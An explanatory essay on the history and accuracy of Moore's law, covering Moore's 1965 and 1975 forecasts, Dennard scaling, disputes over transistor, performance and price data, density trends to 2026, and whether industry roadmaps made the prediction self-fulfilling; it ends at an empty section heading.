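# Moore's law as a forecasting heuristic: smooth trends, branching technologies and forecasts of AI

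## What did Gordon Moore predict, and what does "Moore's law" mean today?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published it in 1965 with an interval of one year. In 1975 he lengthened the interval to two years. The law is now the standard example of a technology that improves at a steady exponential rate, and forecasters have used it as a pattern for many other things, including artificial intelligence. Moore predicted a total, the number of components on a chip, and said much less about which designs would make it possible. The main question about the law as a forecasting tool is whether totals are easier to foresee than designs, and how far ahead.

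### Transistors, chips and yield

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and computers use transistors to calculate and to store data. Around 1960, engineers still built most circuits by hand, wiring single transistors to other parts such as resistors and capacitors on a board. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds these components and the wiring between them on one small piece of silicon. Manufacturers make many chips at a time on a silicon disc, called a wafer, and then cut it up. Some of the chips are defective, and the share that works is called the yield.

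Early chips were expensive. Chris Mack, a specialist in printing chip patterns, recalled in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that their only real customers were NASA and the American military. Sceptics argued that chips would always be expensive, as Moore recounted at a public event transcribed by Microprocessor Report (2005). If only 20% of transistors work, they reasoned, a chip with eight of them works with probability 0.2 to the eighth power, or about once in 390,000 tries. They wrongly assumed that transistors fail independently. Mack explained that defects take up space, so one flaw can ruin two neighbouring transistors at once, and making two side by side carries about the same risk as making one alone.

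### The cheapest chip of each year

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, a short article for the trade magazine *Electronics*, answered the sceptics with an argument about cost. A simple chip needs much the same piece of silicon and much the same package however many components it carries, so doubling the components nearly halves the cost of each. But as the circuit grows, more of the chips come out spoiled, and past some point the loss from spoiled chips outweighs the saving. In symbols:

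cost per component = C / (N × Y)

Here C is the cost of making one chip, N the number of components on it and Y the yield, which falls as N rises.

Moore gave no formula for yield, but a simple one shows why the most economical number of components per chip changes. Suppose fatal defects occur at random and each added component brings an average of *a* defects. A chip with N components then has a yield of e^(−aN), and the cost per component is lowest when N = 1/a. If engineers halve *a*, either through cleaner manufacturing or by shrinking components so that defects hit them less often, the most economical number of components doubles and each component costs half as much.

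Each year therefore has a number of components per chip at which the cost per component is lowest. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with the manufacturing cost per component falling to a tenth of its 1965 level. Manufacturers could build chips with more components in the same year at a higher cost per component, but Moore's forecast did not cover those chips.

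### Ten doublings

For the longer forecast Moore drew a line through five points. They began with Fairchild's single transistor of 1959 and ended with a chip of roughly 64 components that the company was about to release. One component doubled every year for six years does give 64, and ten more doublings give

64 × 2^10 = 64 × 1,024 = 65,536,

which is the "65 000" of Moore's article for 1975.

Moore's numbers are slightly inconsistent. Microprocessor Report (2004) pointed out that the 50 components in his text, doubled yearly, would become 1,600 by 1970 and 51,200 by 1975. The likely reason, according to Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, is that Moore merged two arguments. One used his cost curves, whose minimum moved from about 10 components in 1962 to 50 in 1965, and the other used component counts from actual chips, which he presented as the cheapest ones. The cost curves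 alone imply slower growth, with a doubling every 15 or 16 months up to 1965 and every 14 months from then until 1970, when the count reaches 1,000. Continuing at that last rate would have given about 20,000 components in 1975, less than a third of the published figure.

Moore presented his forecast as approximate, calling the rate "roughly a factor of two per year" and the longer term "a bit more uncertain". In 2005 he said he had only wanted to convince customers that chips would be the cheap way to make electronics, and had never expected the forecast to be precise. He was more definite on one technical point, arguing that the wafers of 1965 had room for 65,000 components and that existing optical methods could print them, so only engineering effort was needed.

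The arithmetic of the extrapolation applies to any exponential trend. A quantity that starts at N₀ and doubles every T years reaches, after t years,

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

The doubling time T equals ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g, where g is the continuous growth rate per year. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/T,

so the logarithm rises by one in every doubling time. On a chart whose vertical axis gives the same height to each doubling, exponential growth is a straight line of slope 1/T, and a forecaster can extend it with a ruler. Small changes in the slope of such a line look harmless and are not. The last column of the table gives Microprocessor Report's projections to 2004 from Moore's 50 components.

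| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth in ten years | 50 components in 1965 become, by 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 1,024-fold | 27.4 trillion |
| 18 months | 59% | about 102-fold | 3.3 billion |
| 24 months | 41% | 32-fold | 37 million |

### The revision of 1975

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, a conference talk he gave after his move to Intel, separated the growth since 1959 into its causes. The largest chips had about 20 times the area of the first planar transistor. Finer lines had let about 32 times as many components fit into a given area. Multiplied together, these account for a 640-fold increase, and the yearly doubling called for about 65,000-fold. Moore assigned the missing factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", by which he meant layouts that spend less of the silicon on insulation and wiring and more of it on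 components. (Tuomi disputes the 1975 data point behind this sum.)

Cleverness had contributed more than either of the other causes, but Moore thought it was nearly used up. A new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, packed its storage cells so tightly that almost no wasted space remained. Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, but he expected chip area and line width to keep improving at their old rates. He concluded that by the end of the decade growth "might approximate a doubling every two years, rather than every year". Later versions of the prediction usually omit the "might" and the date. Chip area and line width had together produced a 640-fold increase in 16 years, or a doubling about every 21 months, so two years was a slightly cautious rounding.

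Moore's 1965 forecast extended an existing trend, but in 1975 he predicted that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years, for reasons related to chip design. The charge-coupled memory on which he based this reasoning proved too error-prone to sell, yet microprocessors still grew at about the rate he predicted, according to Mack.

The revision also changed what the law was about, as Tuomi noticed, though Moore did not announce the change. The 1965 forecast concerned the chip with the lowest cost per component. The main graph of 1975 showed "complex integrated circuits", the most complex the industry could make. By 1979 Moore was labelling the curve a "limit", and most of the Intel chips he plotted that year lay between one and three orders of magnitude below it. A forecast about the most complex chips is a weaker claim in one respect, because a single chip can move the frontier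 even if few people want it, whereas a minimum-cost forecast is about what ordinary buyers will find worth buying.

### Eighteen months, and everything else

Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, named the law, and other people soon used the name for other claims. The best-known variant has a doubling time of 18 months. In 2004, Microprocessor Report attributed this figure to people averaging Moore's 12 and 24 months. David House, a former Intel manager, gave a different explanation at the 2005 event. He said that a doubling of transistors every two years was not much use for selling microprocessors, so Intel's marketing promoted the doubling of their performance about every 18 months. Customers then repeated that number as a statement about transistors. Moore, who was on stage, agreed with this account, and in an interview that Tuomi quotes he said, "I never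 said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years".

If performance were simply the number of transistors times their speed, speed would have to rise by about 12% a year, on top of the two-year doubling in transistor numbers, to match House's figure. But performance also depends on how many instructions a processor carries out per clock tick. Tuomi gives the example of the Intel 8088, which took an average of 12 clock ticks to carry out one instruction, while processors of around 2000 could carry out three or more instructions per tick.

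Even the chip industry was inconsistent about the doubling time. The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the industry's shared document of technical targets, defined Moore's law with an 18-month doubling, but Tuomi found that its near-term forecasts for microprocessors were based on a three-year doubling. Over a decade, doubling every 18 months gives about hundredfold growth, while doubling every three years gives about tenfold.

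Tuomi also followed the law as it moved away from counting components, and each move brought in an assumption that Moore had not made:

- The processing power of a chip doubles every 18 months. This assumes that designers turn extra components into useful work at a constant rate.
- Computing power doubles every 18 months. Whole computers now have to keep pace with their processors, including the memory, the disks and the software.
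- The price of computing power halves every 18 months. Here the market must pass the technical gain on to buyers.

Any of these could be true, as Tuomi granted, but each needs its own evidence, because data on component counts cannot establish them.

Within the industry, Moore's law took on another meaning. Chip makers used to name each generation of technology after the capacity of its memory chips, but in the early 1990s they began naming it after the size of the features they could print. Mack describes this as a change from putting more components on each chip to making each transistor smaller and cheaper, even if the number per chip stays the same. This is much of what engineers have since meant by Moore's law, and it is arguably closer to Moore's 1965 concern with cost than his 1975 focus on the most complex chips was.

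Outside the industry, the phrase came to mean accelerating technology in general. Microprocessor Report's 2004 collection of misuses includes applying it to disk capacity, network bandwidth, digital camera resolution and the business fortunes of the software company Netscape. At the 2005 event, an audience member asked Moore whether his observation also held for genetics, robotics and nanotechnology. Moore said he was happy to take credit for all of them but, when pressed on whether it was valid in those fields, replied that he had not made the plots himself.

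### Why the versions seemed interchangeable

For about three decades a person could mix up these versions and seldom be caught, and much of the reason is a set of rules known as Dennard scaling. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens to a transistor when engineers shrink all its dimensions by some factor k and lower its voltage by the same factor. It takes up 1/k² of the area. It also switches k times faster, the result that Computer History Museum's *1974* singles out. The power it uses is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt) times the square of the voltage times the switching rate, which gives

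(1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k².

So k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, and because each uses 1/k² of the power, the heat per unit of area does not change. With k at about 1.4, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, each running 40% faster, with no more heat. Moore had made the same point in 1965, without the derivation, when he wrote that shrinking allowed "higher speed for the same power per unit area".

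The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that the doublings could continue for so long because heat stayed constant. Otherwise, a chip that kept gaining transistors would eventually have melted. The gain in speed linked the component count to performance. If shrinking alone doubles the number of transistors every two years, and each also runs 1.4 times faster, their combined switching capacity grows 2.8-fold in that time, or doubles every 16 months. Larger chips supplied part of the real doubling and brought no extra speed. If they supplied a third of it, capacity doubles every 18 months, which is House's figure. This is an idealisation, since no processor keeps all its transistors busy, but it suggests why his figure fitted so well with Moore's.

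Transistors also became cheaper as they shrank, because manufacturers kept the cost of each square centimetre of finished silicon roughly constant for decades. A transistor that needed half the area cost about half as much. Components per chip, speed and computing power per dollar all rose together, so the growth rate of one was usually a good approximation for the others. After Dennard scaling broke down in the early 2000s, transistors kept getting cheaper for some years, but smaller ones were no longer automatically faster.

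## How closely have chips followed the law?

Component counts have followed Moore's law most closely. The largest memory chips doubled their count about every 20 months between 1975 and 1995, and Intel's largest processors doubled theirs about every two years from 1971 to 2000. Performance and price improved faster than that in the late 1990s but later much more slowly, and transistors now shrink much more slowly than before. Some of the published disagreement about whether the law held is about data, but more of it arises because people use "Moore's law" to refer to different measures.

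### The first decade and its missing years

The Computer History Museum's *1965* treats Moore's forecast of about 65,000 components by 1975 as realised. Tuomi considers it wrong, and on a strict reading he is right. Moore's evidence in 1975 was a charge-coupled memory chip holding 16,384 bits. His *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) put it at 32,000 components, counting two for each bit. That is nine doublings in ten years from the 64-component chip of 1965, one fewer than he had predicted. An error of a factor of two is small beside a 512-fold increase. The result also does not depend on the charge-coupled chip, because Intel introduced an ordinary 16-kilobit memory with about as many components in the same year.

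The forecast does worse when judged by its wording about cost. Tuomi points out that 16-kilobit memories were available in 1976, but that shipping volumes, a rough sign of when a chip is cheapest to make, suggest they reached that point in about 1983. By that test, Moore's date was about eight years too early.

Every chart of the law depends on which date it assigns to each chip. The industry's roadmap distinguishes the year when a company first demonstrates a chip from the years of samples, volume production and lowest cost. Tuomi gives the example of the one-gigabit memory chip, which manufacturers demonstrated in 1997, sampled in 1999 and expected to produce in volume in 2003. At one doubling every two years, the difference between the first and last of those dates amounts to a factor of eight. If a chart used the same kind of date for every chip, the choice would only shift the trend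 line sideways without changing its slope, but most charts do not state which date they use.

The graph that Moore showed in 1975 also has no chips between 1965 and 1968. He explained in 1979 that it had been difficult to find any product from those years whose complexity came close to the limit. Packages could not carry enough wires out of a complex chip, and complex chips tended to be so specialised that customers ordered only 10 to 100 of each type. Calculators and memory chips solved these problems for the industry because a few designs of each sold in large numbers.

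Leaving those years out makes sense if the line represents the most that manufacturing could achieve. But it also protects the line from contrary evidence, because any chip below it is treated as having missed the limit, even if the limit was actually lower. Robert Noyce, Intel's other co-founder, reprinted the graph in *Science* in 1977 with a label that mentioned only "circuit complexity", so readers could not tell that Moore had selected the chips.

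Accounts also differ on how Moore divided up the growth between 1959 and 1975. Because his factors (20 for larger chips, 32 for finer lines and about 100 for cleverness) multiply, their shares only make sense on a logarithmic scale:

log(20 × 32) / log(20 × 32 × 100) = log 640 / log 64,000 ≈ 0.58.

Larger chips and finer lines therefore explain 58% of the growth, and cleverness explains 42%. In 1995 Moore recalled having described the split as half and half, and added that larger chips and finer lines came to "more like 60 percent". Some later accounts attribute more than two-thirds of the growth to those two factors, but neither of Moore's texts supports that figure. Tuomi objects that the calculation requires a chip with 64,000 components, while the one on the graph had 32,000. With 32,000 components, cleverness contributes a factor of 50, or about 38% of the growth. That is still more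 than larger chips or finer lines contributed separately, as Moore concluded.

### A better calculation than forecast

Moore predicted that the slowdown would not begin until about 1980 because he knew that Intel was almost ready to announce a 64-kilobit charge-coupled memory and was developing a 256-kilobit version. Then engineers discovered that memory chips were losing bits at random. Alpha particles from the packaging material were releasing enough charge in the silicon to erase a stored bit, and charge-coupled chips were especially sensitive to them. Intel never sold the larger versions.

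Growth slowed at once. According to Tuomi, Intel's first 64-kilobit memory of any kind came in 1979, four years and two doublings after the 16-kilobit chip of 1975. Moore said in 1995 that he had relied on "too much information" in 1975 and should have trusted his own calculation, which implied a doubling about every 21 months from 1975. The 64-megabit memory that he expected to see on sale in 1995 was 12 doublings up from the 16-kilobit chip, or one doubling every 20 months. Line widths stayed almost exactly on their old trend for the whole period, while chip area grew slightly more slowly than before.

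So Moore's knowledge of particular designs made his forecast of the total worse. His general engineering knowledge helped, though, because if he had only extrapolated the measured totals, he would have predicted another decade of yearly doublings.

### Eighteen months and 26 months from the same chips

Memory chips allow a cleaner test of Moore's law than most chips do, because they consist of one small cell repeated many times. Across 43 memory chips from five generations, sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months. The fitted curve accounts for 76% of the variation between chips. This is decent support for exponential growth but a weak test of Moore's law as a prediction, because the 26-month doubling time was estimated from the same data.

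The number of bits per chip grew faster. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Flamm (2018) describes how, from the mid-1970s, manufacturers brought out a new generation of memory about every three years, each with four times the capacity of the last. That is equivalent to doubling every 18 months, and Flamm thinks the popular version of the law came from this, which is a third explanation of its origin. The difference between 18 and 26 months is due to the chips getting larger, and their area must have doubled about every five years. Data from the memory industry therefore support both numbers.

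### Tuomi against Kurzweil

Tuomi claimed in 2002 that Moore's law "never was valid". His main evidence was a chart of all Intel's processors, including the cheap and mobile versions that most charts leave out. On the trend line, transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who believes that technological progress accelerates, replied in 2003 by counting 13 doublings in the 26 years from the Intel 8080 to the Pentium 4, or one every two years.

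Tuomi's own figures match Kurzweil's count. They put the 8080 at about 4,500 transistors and the Pentium 4 at about 42 million, a 9,300-fold increase, or 13.2 doublings. From Intel's first processor, the 4004 of 1971, to 2000, the count doubled every 24.5 months on average. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019) also reports a doubling about every 24 months over 40 years. Tuomi calculated that doubling every two years from the 4004 would overshoot the Pentium 4 by 10 million transistors, or about a quarter, after 29 years. Doubling every 18 months would overshoot it by 1.4 billion, so that version of the law is plainly false for processors.

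His doubling times are longer largely because of which chips he includes. Companies keep releasing inexpensive models with old designs for years, and his trend gives these the same weight as the newest models. For the middle period, he mentions a 1988 chip with 275,000 transistors and one from late 1992 with 1.4 million. Those two alone give a doubling time of 20 to 26 months, compared with 33 months for the trend through every model.

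His last trend also ends just before a jump. A Celeron processor that Intel released in June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors. The next version, a couple of months later, had 19 million because Intel had moved a block of fast memory, called cache, onto the same piece of silicon as the processor. Memory packs more tightly than the rest of a processor, so the count rose faster than the processor's ability to calculate. Those transistors count towards Moore's law like any others, but they make the total a worse guide to processing power.

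Kurzweil's method has the opposite weakness, because comparing two end points doesn't show how closely chips followed the line between them. Doubling every two years from the 4004 gives about 18 million transistors for 1997, but that year's Pentium II had 7.5 million. The forecast was too high by a factor of 2.5 in 1997, though three years later, at the end of the three decades, it was accurate to within a quarter.

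Kurzweil and Tuomi therefore hardly disagree about the data. Kurzweil asked how far the best chips had advanced over a generation, while Tuomi asked whether processors in general had advanced regularly. Tuomi's claim that the law "never was valid" is too strong for component counts on the most advanced chips, but he was right that growth was irregular and that the evidence people cited for an 18-month doubling often contradicted it.

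### Performance and the price of computing

The choice of measure matters more for performance. Tuomi found that the number of instructions Intel processors could carry out per second grew about tenfold in the ten years from 1971, doubling roughly every three years, and grew at a similar rate in the next decade. Flamm used a later set of standard test programs, the SPEC benchmarks, on Intel's desktop processors. On the whole-number arithmetic tests, performance rose by 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, doubling every 18 months. Growth fell to about 33% a year up to 2004, and to 17% a year from 2005 to 2016, a doubling every 53 months. Performance on mathematical programs grew somewhat faster in the last period, at 25% a year.

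David House's 18-month doubling thus fits the late 1990s very well, but not the years before or after. Clock speeds stopped rising around 2004, which explains much of the later slowdown. These tests also run one program at a time, so they measure little of the benefit of putting several processors on a chip. Tuomi notes that manufacturers learned to tune their software to the test programs, which was one reason for revising the tests in 1992.

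A computer that costs the same as last year's may do much more, so economists adjust prices for quality, mainly in two ways. A matched-model index tracks the price of the same model over time. For a hedonic index, economists estimate from many models what buyers pay for each characteristic, such as speed or memory, and use the estimates to compare products that differ.

Tuomi collected studies of both kinds and concluded that the price of computing had fallen by 20 to 30% a year up to the early 1990s. He translated this into a halving every 45 to 32 months, which is a slip. The halving time for a yearly fall of *d* is

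ln 2 / −ln(1 − d),

which gives about 37 months at 20% and 23 months at 30%. Prices still did not halve every 18 months, but at the faster end they kept up with a two-year law. For the late 1990s the answer depends on the method. One estimate that Tuomi reports has desktop computers falling by 41% a year from 1994 to 1999, a halving every 16 months. Another has personal computers falling by about 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, a halving every 45 months.

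### When did chips stop getting cheaper so quickly?

Flamm began with what Moore's law should do to manufacturing cost:

cost per transistor = (cost of processing each unit of silicon area) × (area per transistor).

The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a node. A new node traditionally halved the area of a transistor, while larger wafers kept the processing cost per unit of area nearly constant. Until the mid-1990s new nodes came about every three years, so the cost per transistor should have fallen by 21% a year. They then came every two years, which implies a fall of 29% a year. Flamm treats 20 to 30% a year as the minimum price decline that should occur in a competitive market, before counting any improvement in design.

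The table gives his price figures and the halving times calculated from them. Memory prices up to 1999 come from one index for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Later figures show the range across Korean and Japanese indexes, which also cover flash memory.

| Product | Period | Price change per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1974–1980 | −46% | 14 months |
| Memory | 1980–1985 | −43% | 15 months |
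| Memory | 1985–1990 | −25% | 29 months |
| Memory | 1990–1995 | −17% | 44 months |
| Memory | 1995–1999 | −46% | 13 months |
| Memory | 1999–2005 | −24% to −32% | 22–30 months |
| Memory | 2005–2011 | −27% to −38% | 17–27 months |
| Memory | 2011–2016 | +2% to −14% | 57 months at best |
| Intel desktop processors | 1998–2001 | −73% | 6 months |
| Intel desktop processors | 2001–2004 | −50% | 12 months |
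| Intel desktop processors | 2004–2006 | −14% | 56 months |
| Intel desktop processors | 2006–2009 | −37% | 18 months |
| Intel desktop processors | 2009–2010 | −14% | 57 months |
| Intel desktop processors | 2010–2014 | −3% | over 20 years |

Memory prices fell more slowly from 1985 to 1995, but this coincided with trade disputes that propped up prices, so a slower fall in prices need not mean slower technical progress. The slowdown after 2011 is harder to explain without a slowdown in technology, because it appears in both memory and processors. The official American price index for microprocessors agrees with Flamm's, falling only 3% a year from 2011 to 2015.

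Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2015) dispute the processor figures. According to Flamm, they argue that Intel stopped cutting the list prices of its older chips after about 2006 and gave large customers private discounts instead, so those list prices no longer reflect what buyers pay. Using only recently introduced chips, and measuring quality by a benchmark score and power use, they found that prices fell by about 40% a year in both 2000–2008 and 2008–2012.

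Flamm tested the claim about discounts using shop prices for 163 Intel processors from 2000 to 2010. If hidden discounts on older chips had grown after 2006, shop prices should have started to drop further below Intel's list prices as chips aged. He found a small discount of about 0.6% per month of a chip's age, and it was no larger after 2006 than before. This is fairly good evidence against their explanation, but it doesn't cover large computer makers, which buy under confidential contracts. The shop prices also end in January 2011, before most of the period in which list prices barely moved.

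The rest of the dispute is about how to measure quality. Flamm attributes the 40% estimate mainly to the use of a benchmark score in place of a fuller list of chip characteristics. His own performance figures suggest a rate well between 3% and 40%. If new chips had sold at constant prices while performance rose by 17 to 25% a year, the price of a given amount of performance would have fallen by about 15 to 20% a year. This rough check leaves out the gains from running programs in parallel. Prices also depend on competition. Intel set out to raise its profit margins from about 2010, when its rival AMD was weak, so costs may have kept falling faster than prices.

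Direct evidence on cost is of limited help because Intel's figures conflict. Intel showed its shareholders charts of cost per transistor in 2012 and 2015. The first shows cost falling by 89% between the 2004 and 2012 nodes, while the second shows a fall of 74% over the same nodes. The earlier chart also shows progress slowing after 2007, while the later one shows it speeding up. Flamm thinks the likely reason is that Intel changed its definition of density from the number of transistors on real chips to a theoretical figure that ignores the extra space real wiring needs.

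Other companies reported that their costs had stopped falling. Nvidia and AMD, which design graphics chips and pay contract manufacturers to make them, skipped the node of 2012 and stayed on the previous one for five years. Part of the difference between them and Intel is scale. To print a design, a manufacturer needs a set of masks, which work like stencils. A set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at the node of the early 2000s and $10 million to $18 million at the node Intel introduced in 2014. Spread over 5,000 wafers, the cost of the masks rose from about $90–140 per wafer to $2,000–3,600, when processing a wafer cost perhaps $6,000–10,000. Intel made several hundred million processors a year, so it could spread the expense over many more wafers. Intel and these companies could therefore both be right about their own costs, and there was no longer a single cost per transistor for the whole industry.

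### Density, cost and new generations by 2026

The regular two-year interval between nodes ended in 2014, at least for Intel, whose next node was due nearly four years later. Counting nodes has since become a poor guide to progress, because manufacturers kept lowering the number in a node's name after it had stopped matching any length on the transistor. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, went from "5 nm" in 2020 through "3 nm" to "2 nm" about five years later, a pace that looks close to the old schedule.

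In *Moore's Law, past and future*, the physicist Richard Jones used a measure that does not depend on the names of chip generations. He multiplied the smallest distance between neighbouring wires by the smallest distance between neighbouring transistor gates (the electrodes that switch them), which gives the minimum area a transistor can occupy. From 1994 to 2002, density by this measure doubled every 2.2 years (26 months), the same rate as for memory chips in the previous two decades. Progress then slowed slightly until 2009. In 2012 manufacturers turned the transistor's channel on its side to form an upright fin, which kept the trend going for about another decade. Density at the "2 nm" node, which replaces the fin with stacked wires surrounded by the gate, confirms what Jones calls a "marked levelling off".

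He concludes that Moore's law in the strict sense "has run its course". The levelling off is probably real, but the recent data are less reliable than the early data. From 2017 on, his figures come from successive editions of a roadmap published by the engineering society IEEE, and some are projections. The minimum area, like Intel's revised density, is also theoretical, and real layouts are less dense.

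Slower shrinking makes it less certain that each new node will lower the cost per transistor. According to Intel's 2015 figures, processing a given area of silicon cost 29% more at the 2014 node than at the previous one. Cost per transistor still fell because density rose by much more, but a 29% rise in density would only have offset the extra processing cost. New nodes now also require machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light and cost more than $100 million each. Flamm's cost and price series end before these machines came into use, so they don't show whether transistors are still getting cheaper in 2026.

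According to Jones, the 2023 edition of the IEEE roadmap projects one more version of the stacked-wire transistor. Then, in 2031, manufacturers would start stacking one transistor on top of another, roughly doubling the number in a given area. The roadmap projects no further shrinking after that, so any growth in density would have to come from adding layers of circuits. The number of components on a chip could keep rising this way for some time, but manufacturers have to make each extra layer, so there is less reason to expect the cost of a transistor to fall as well.

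## Did the prediction cause its own success?

Component counts on the most advanced chips stayed close to Moore's curve for decades. A common explanation is that the prediction was self-fulfilling because the industry believed it and worked to make it come true. For this to be true, firms had to know the target, the target had to change what they invested, and the investment had to change how fast chips improved. There is good evidence that firms knew the target by the mid-1980s, and fair evidence that it shaped their investment from the 1990s. It is much less certain that this changed the rate of progress. Belief also cannot explain why component counts grew fastest before the law was famous, or why progress slowed while everyone in the industry still knew the target.

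Moore himself came to accept this explanation, and in a 1996 article quoted in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* he called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it left the curve. Carver Mead said that the law was "about human belief", not physics. Moore was a little more cautious in a later interview quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, saying that the law "almost drove" the industry. Both men knew the industry from the inside, but neither could observe how it would have developed without the prediction.

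### When did companies start planning around the law?

Moore's own recollection counts against the claim that his prediction caused its own early success. In 2005 he said of his 1975 forecast that he didn't think anybody had planned their business around it or even paid it any attention. Yet in the ten years before that forecast, when the prediction had the least influence, the number of components on the most complex chips grew about 512-fold, faster than in any later decade.

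Companies could still act on the expectation of cheaper chips without having heard of a law. Tuomi describes how Robert Noyce, at Fairchild in the early 1960s, promised to sell chips for much less than they cost to make because he expected the cost to fall. After Noyce and Moore founded Intel, this became normal practice in the industry. The historian Christophe Lécuyer also describes Moore's law as a planning and marketing tool at Fairchild and Intel. Moore's recollection may therefore be more accurate for the rest of the industry than for his own companies.

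By the mid-1980s people in the industry commonly identified its pace with Moore's law. But by then companies had another reason to keep up.

### Competition in memory chips

In the late 1970s chip makers settled on similar manufacturing methods and a few standard products, the most important of which was DRAM. Before that, companies had made many incompatible kinds of chip. Only a few firms could build each new one, and when those firms were late, the whole generation was delayed. Standard products made it easier for new companies to enter, because a newcomer could concentrate on manufacturing a known design well. From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government brought five electronics companies together for joint research and paid 40% of the cost.

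Most American companies tried to build the 64-kilobit memory chip with new techniques they would need for the following generation, ran into problems and were late. Japanese companies enlarged their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Manufacturing costs fell quickly as production grew, so the first companies to sell a chip could undercut later entrants. By 1983 Japanese firms had three-quarters of the world market for DRAM.

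A memory maker in this position could follow Moore's law without believing in it. It only had to know that customers expected a chip with four times the capacity in about three years, and that a rival would sell them one. Companies also lost by aiming too high, since waiting for better technology gave the market to a competitor. These pressures explain the regular pace at least as well as belief does, but they don't explain why each generation took three years rather than two or five. Mark Kryder, then chief technical officer of the disk maker Seagate, offered a partial answer in The Technium. He said companies need a year or two to design, test and market an improvement, and engineers can usually deliver about a factor of two in that time.

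### The roadmaps

The target became explicit in the early 1990s, when an American research consortium called SEMATECH sponsored a national roadmap. According to Flamm, the roadmap was meant to bring in new manufacturing technology sooner and so make American chip makers more competitive. As manufacturers came to rely on suppliers all over the world, the national document grew into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. David Brock, a historian of Moore's law, thinks the roadmap turned the prediction into a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it "spelled out what needed to be accomplished, and when".

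The historian Cyrus Mody, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, explains why chip makers needed such a document. A new manufacturing process depends on tools and materials from many companies, and each has to start work years in advance without seeing exactly what the others are doing. Coordination was harder because chip makers had given up much of their own long-range research. Fairchild and Intel led this change by keeping their researchers close to the factory and leaving basic research to companies such as IBM.

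Suppose a chemical company is developing a light-sensitive coating for a new generation of chips. The coating earns nothing until the printing machines are ready, but if it is two years late, a competitor already has the customers. The company therefore does best by aiming for the date when it expects everyone else to be ready. When companies plan around a published date, they can make it come true, provided the work is feasible by then. A somewhat earlier or later date might also have come true. Mody adds that even chief executives feel bound by Moore's law because they believe their partners and competitors are bound by it.

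Some direct evidence suggests that the roadmap affected investment. Raj Gupta, who ran the materials company Rohm and Haas, said that the roadmap specified for suppliers what performance was needed from new materials "and by which date". This is testimony, not data on spending, but Gupta's company had to pay for the research.

### Did the roadmap shorten the interval from three years to two?

The best evidence that a shared target changed the rate of progress comes from the mid-1990s, when new nodes began to arrive every two years instead of every three. Flamm concludes that explicit coordination "apparently succeeded" in raising the pace for over a decade. The timing fits, and the roadmap's sponsors had wanted a faster pace. But there are several reasons to doubt that the roadmap alone caused the speedup.

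Intel had already moved to two-year steps for reasons of its own. It stopped making DRAM in 1985, and its manufacturing then fell behind that of the companies that still did. Flamm's comparison of when Intel and the memory makers first used each node shows how it caught up:

| Node | Intel's first use | Years behind the memory makers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nm | 1989 | 2 |
| 800 nm | 1991 | 3 |
| 350 nm | 1995 | 1 |
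| 250 nm | 1997 | 0 |

Intel took two years between the last two rows, so the memory makers took three. On these figures, the most advanced manufacturers had not yet sped up by 1997. A company that is catching up can move faster than the leaders because others have already shown what works, but this cannot explain why Intel kept to roughly two-year steps for another 17 years after it caught up.

The date of the change is also disputed. Industry roadmaps first put it at 1995, but editions after 2004 moved it to 1998. Flamm sides with the economists Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, who place it closer to the mid-1990s. The earlier date makes it less likely that the roadmap caused the change. Companies plan a new process years ahead, so a document from the early 1990s would have had very little time to affect the nodes of 1995.

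Moore gave a different account of the change. He said that once companies recognised that a new generation came every three years, they began to move to two years "to get a bit ahead of the competition", and he added, "We changed the slope". In this account, companies treated the known trend as a figure to beat and so made it wrong, which is the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The acceleration also barely shows in the density of chips. If each node halves the area of a transistor, then moving from three years to two between nodes should cut the doubling time of density from 36 months to 24. But the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months before the change, and by Richard Jones's measure density doubled at about the same rate after it. The two series measure different things, and the earlier one includes gains from better memory cells as well as from finer lines. The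 quicker succession of nodes may mostly have made up for gains that clever design no longer supplied. In that case the roadmap may have had a real effect, but by helping to prevent a slowdown rather than by causing the acceleration that the node dates suggest.

Later events show that a target does little on its own. In 2005 Intel expected the industry to move to 450 mm wafers at the 22 nm node to hold down processing costs. Intel adopted that node in 2012 without the larger wafers, and no manufacturer had introduced them by 2017. Intel had also built its product schedule and marketing around a two-year cycle, with a new node one year and a new processor design the next, which it called "tick-tock" from 2007. It was the most aggressive adopter of new nodes and had strong commercial reasons to stay on schedule, but the next node after 2014 took about four years. Intel acknowledged the end of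 tick-tock in its 2016 annual report.

The international roadmap ended in 2016 too. Flamm dates its last official edition, which was incomplete, to 2012, and reports that Intel and other companies withdrew around then. The loss of coordination may have caused the slowdown, but companies also have less use for a shared schedule when they no longer expect to meet it, so the order of events does not show which caused which.

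### Steady progress without a shared target

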